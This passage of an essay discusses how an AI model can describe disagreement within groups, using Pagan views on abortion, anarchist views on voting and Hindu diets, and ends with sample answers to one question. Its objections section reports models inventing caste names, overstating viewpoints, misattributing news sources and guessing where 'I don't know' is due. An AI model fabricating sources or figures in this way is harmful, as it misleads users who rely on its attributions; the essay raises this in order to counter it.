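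Some Pagans disagree. WORLD's *Pro-life pagans join Christians to defend babies* features two officers of the club Pro-Life Pagans, who both consider themselves witches. Wiccans can also use the Rede to argue for either side, because "harm none" doesn't settle whether a fetus counts. A reader asked the Witches&Pagans advice column *Good Witch vs. Bad Witch* that question. The Pluralism Project's *Contributing to the Common Good* notes that Wiccans consider the Rede when thinking about abortion and that individuals may reach different ethical conclusions.

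Data on U.S. Pagans' views of abortion are poor. Marchetti (2021), in *A Political Profile of U.S. Pagans*, studied a representative sample and found that Pagans were relatively liberal. But she examined their views on the environment, LGBT issues, working women and immigration, not abortion (The Wild Hunt, *Research examines political profile of U.S. Pagans*, 2021). Inferring their views on abortion from these results would be risky, because Pagans were slightly less favourable towards immigration than other Americans.

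The nearest figure comes from a broader category. Pew Research Center's *Views about abortion among Other Faiths by religious group* reports that in 2014, 80% of Americans in "New Age" religions thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 16% thought it should be illegal. Pew Research Center's *Religious Composition of U.S. Adults* (2015) puts this whole family at 0.4% of adults and Pagans and Wiccans at 0.3%, so they were roughly three-quarters of it. If all the others supported legal abortion, they would account for 25 of the 80 percentage points, and the share among Pagans would be

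(80 − 25) / 75 ≈ 73%.

If support was concentrated among Pagans instead, it could be as high as 100%. The sample of 141 adds a sampling error of at least seven points either way, and the population shares are rounded. The data justify saying that most American Pagans probably supported legal abortion in 2014, but not giving a percentage. Newer data may not help much, since the margin of error for the New Age group in Pew Research Center's *2023-24 U.S. Religious Landscape Study Interactive Database* (2025) is 10.4 points.

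An assistant can therefore use survey percentages only with a careful explanation. It can describe the range of reasons well, provided it attributes each to the organisation that published it and not to all Wiccans or Heathens. It can also report common ground among the organisations, but should be more careful about claiming common ground among Pagans. Patheos' *Not the End* (2009) shows how easily a writer can confuse the two. The essay argues that Pagan traditions can't condone forced pregnancy because of their "shared belief in freedom", which presents one author's argument as a premise that all Pagans accept.

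### Anarchists and voting

Refusing to vote for a government is the classic position in anarchist writing. The French geographer Élisée Reclus wrote in 1885 that to vote is to abdicate, because voters hand their power to people who will become their masters. In a 1910 essay, Emma Goldman accepted that women had as much right to vote as men but denied that voting would free them. Malatesta debated the question in 1897 with Saverio Merlino, an old comrade who had come to favour taking part in elections. Malatesta objected that elections teach workers to wait for others to act for them.

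Other anarchists have voted or stood for office. Proudhon won a seat in the French National Assembly in 1848 and later complained that it had cut him off from the people he was meant to represent. Lysander Spooner argued that people who are taxed and governed without their agreement may vote in self-defence, and that doing so doesn't amount to consent. The American linguist Noam Chomsky, who has long identified with anarchism, advised voters in 2016 to support the less harmful of the two main candidates where the race was close, then get back to organising. Murray Bookchin wanted radicals to win local elections so that they could transfer power to citizens' assemblies, though he later gave up the anarchist label.

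Spanish anarchists show how far practice can depart from doctrine. The anarcho-syndicalist union CNT campaigned hard for abstention before the 1933 election, which the right won. In February 1936, when thousands of political prisoners were hoping for an amnesty from the left, it campaigned much less, and many of its members seem to have voted. By November, during the civil war, four anarchists had joined the government.

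Without a survey of anarchists, an assistant can't say what share of them hold each view on voting. "Anarchists don't vote" is a reasonable summary of the older literature but a bad prediction of what individual anarchists do. The usual grouping of anarchists by their views on property doesn't work well either, because those views don't predict views on voting. Rothbard thought voting could be legitimate, while the voluntaryists, who share much of his economics, reject it on principle. Grouping anarchists by argument is more useful. Some think voting lends legitimacy to the state, some think it wastes effort, and some think it can limit harm with little effort.

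The assistant could also ask which kind of voting the user means, because many anarchists who would never vote for a president do vote in their own meetings, as the delegates at anarchist congresses did.

### What should change with the asker

Suppose a caterer wants one line about feeding Hindu guests at a wedding. The line should follow the stricter guests' diets rather than the majority's, since vegetarian food suits nearly everyone. Among 100 guests who matched Pew's figures, 44 would be vegetarian, and only about 16 of those would be willing to eat in a restaurant that also serves meat. About 21 of the 100 would avoid root vegetables such as onion and garlic. A good line would be: "Offer a vegetarian meal without eggs, prepare it separately from any meat, don't serve beef, and ask about onion and garlic." This gives the caterer a cautious menu without claiming that Hindus are vegetarian.

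A pupil writing an essay needs to know what followers of the tradition agree on, where they disagree, and a reason for each side. The assistant should also say where its figures come from, because a pupil may not know that two good surveys can disagree about how many vegetarians there are.

A practising member may be asking for something more personal. If a Bengali Hindu says a colleague has told her that real Hindus don't eat fish, the assistant can begin with Bengal, where eating fish is ordinary even among Brahmins, rather than with a national percentage. It can then explain that vegetarian Hindus elsewhere see it differently. A pregnant Wiccan who asks about abortion may want to know how other Wiccans have reasoned from the Rede. The assistant can set out those arguments, but it has no standing to tell her which is the Wiccan position.

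Someone looking for material against Pagans might ask for proof that they don't value human life. The Aquarian Tabernacle Church's statement about souls finding another womb would serve that purpose well if quoted alone. The assistant should still share the statement, because it is public and people are entitled to criticise it. But the assistant should attribute it to that church, include the church's reasoning and mention that other Pagan groups argue differently. A sympathetic user asking about the statement should get the same facts.

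An assistant can adapt the length, order, vocabulary and examples of an answer to the user, but its claims about who holds a view, how common the view is and how good the evidence is should stay the same. For example, in an answer to a caterer about Hindu diets, the assistant can leave out Shakta goat sacrifice, but it shouldn't tell the caterer that no Hindu eats meat.

### Four objections

Many people want a short answer and will skip anything that looks like a lecture, which is a good reason to be brief. But accuracy often needs few extra words. "Many Hindus are vegetarian, but most in India aren't" is nine words. Users may also mind qualifications less than developers fear. In a large American study in 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people to judge models' answers to political questions. When prompted to be neutral, the models gave more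 ambivalent answers, and people saw them as less slanted. But the study measured only how people perceived political answers, and didn't test whether they learned anything from the ambivalent ones.

A more troubling complaint is that talk of diversity can excuse a harmful practice that most members share. Pew found that 51% of Hindus in India would never eat in the home of someone whose religion has different rules about food. Some see this as piety, while critics see it as part of a system that keeps communities apart. An assistant that said only "customs vary" would hide that this is a majority position. It should give the figure first, then the criticism and the exceptions, such as the South, where 66% of Hindus would eat in such a home. Describing a tradition as more uniform than it is can also do harm. If officials in West Bengal treat one movement's diet as the Hindu diet, children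 who would happily eat eggs may lose them from their school meals, in a country where malnutrition is widespread.

Giving a fringe view equal space can make it look popular. Devoting half of an answer to Pro-Life Pagans would suggest that Pagans are evenly split on abortion, and there is no evidence for that. The group's press coverage can mislead an assistant in the same way, because anti-abortion witches are unusual enough to attract reporters. WORLD and the anti-abortion journal Human Life Review both told what appears to be the same woman's story. Human Life Review reports her impression that there are many Pagans like her, but notes that polls are hard to find. One clause about the group in a short answer is about right. Leaving it out completely would be a mistake, since a user who has met an anti-abortion Pagan would conclude that the assistant was wrong or that the person wasn't really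 Pagan.

The best-supported objection is that a model asked for diversity may invent strands or figures. GPT-4 Turbo made up caste names in its Indian stories, and models tested on debates overestimated the number of viewpoints. In 2025 an international study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found serious sourcing problems, including missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% of assistants' answers about the news. Assistants have improved since then, but there are far fewer good sources on Paganism and anarchism than on the news. People make such errors too. The line "If voting changed anything, they'd make it illegal" is widely attributed to Emma Goldman, though nobody seems to have found it in her writings. A model trained on text that credits her with the line could easily repeat it as evidence of what anarchists think.

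Using generic statements instead wouldn't solve this, because they are just as easy to invent and harder to check. A user can look up whether The Troth issued a statement in 2022, but not whether "Pagans support abortion rights". The better remedy is for the assistant to include only views it can trace to a source, even if that means listing fewer, and to admit when no figure exists. Developers would have to reward that admission in training. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that models guess partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

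### One question at two lengths

The answers below are for a curious adult who asks, "What do Pagans think about abortion?" and gives no other context.

| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "Several Pagan organisations in the United States publicly support legal abortion, though some Pagans oppose it." | Attributes the support to organisations and limits it to one country. The dissenters get a clause, which avoids suggesting an even split. |
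| "Most American Pagans probably support it too, but no good survey has asked them separately." | "Most" rests on the 2014 figure for a wider group, and "probably" reflects its weakness. The user also learns why there is no percentage. |

The long one adds the 2014 figure, two organisations' reasons and a little more about the Pagans who disagree.

| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "Several Pagan organisations in the United States publicly support legal abortion, and most American Pagans probably do too." | Answers the question at once, for a reader who stops here. |
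| "In a 2014 survey, 80% of a small group made up mostly of Pagans and Wiccans thought it should be legal in all or most cases." | Gives the evidence for "most", with its date, and makes clear that the group wasn't only Pagans. |
| "The Aquarian Tabernacle Church, which is Wiccan, teaches that the soul will find another parent." | Names one church instead of "Wiccans", and gives its reason in terms close to its own. |
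| "The Troth, a Heathen organisation, argues that nobody may use another person's body without consent." | Shows that groups can agree about the law for unrelated reasons. Many people outside Paganism would accept this one. |
| "Some Pagans oppose abortion, including a group called Pro-Life Pagans, and Wiccans can differ over how their rule to harm none applies." | Includes the minority without guessing its size, and explains how a shared text can support both sides. |
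| "There seem to be no good figures for Pagans in other countries." | Stops a reader in Britain or Australia from applying the American figure at home. |
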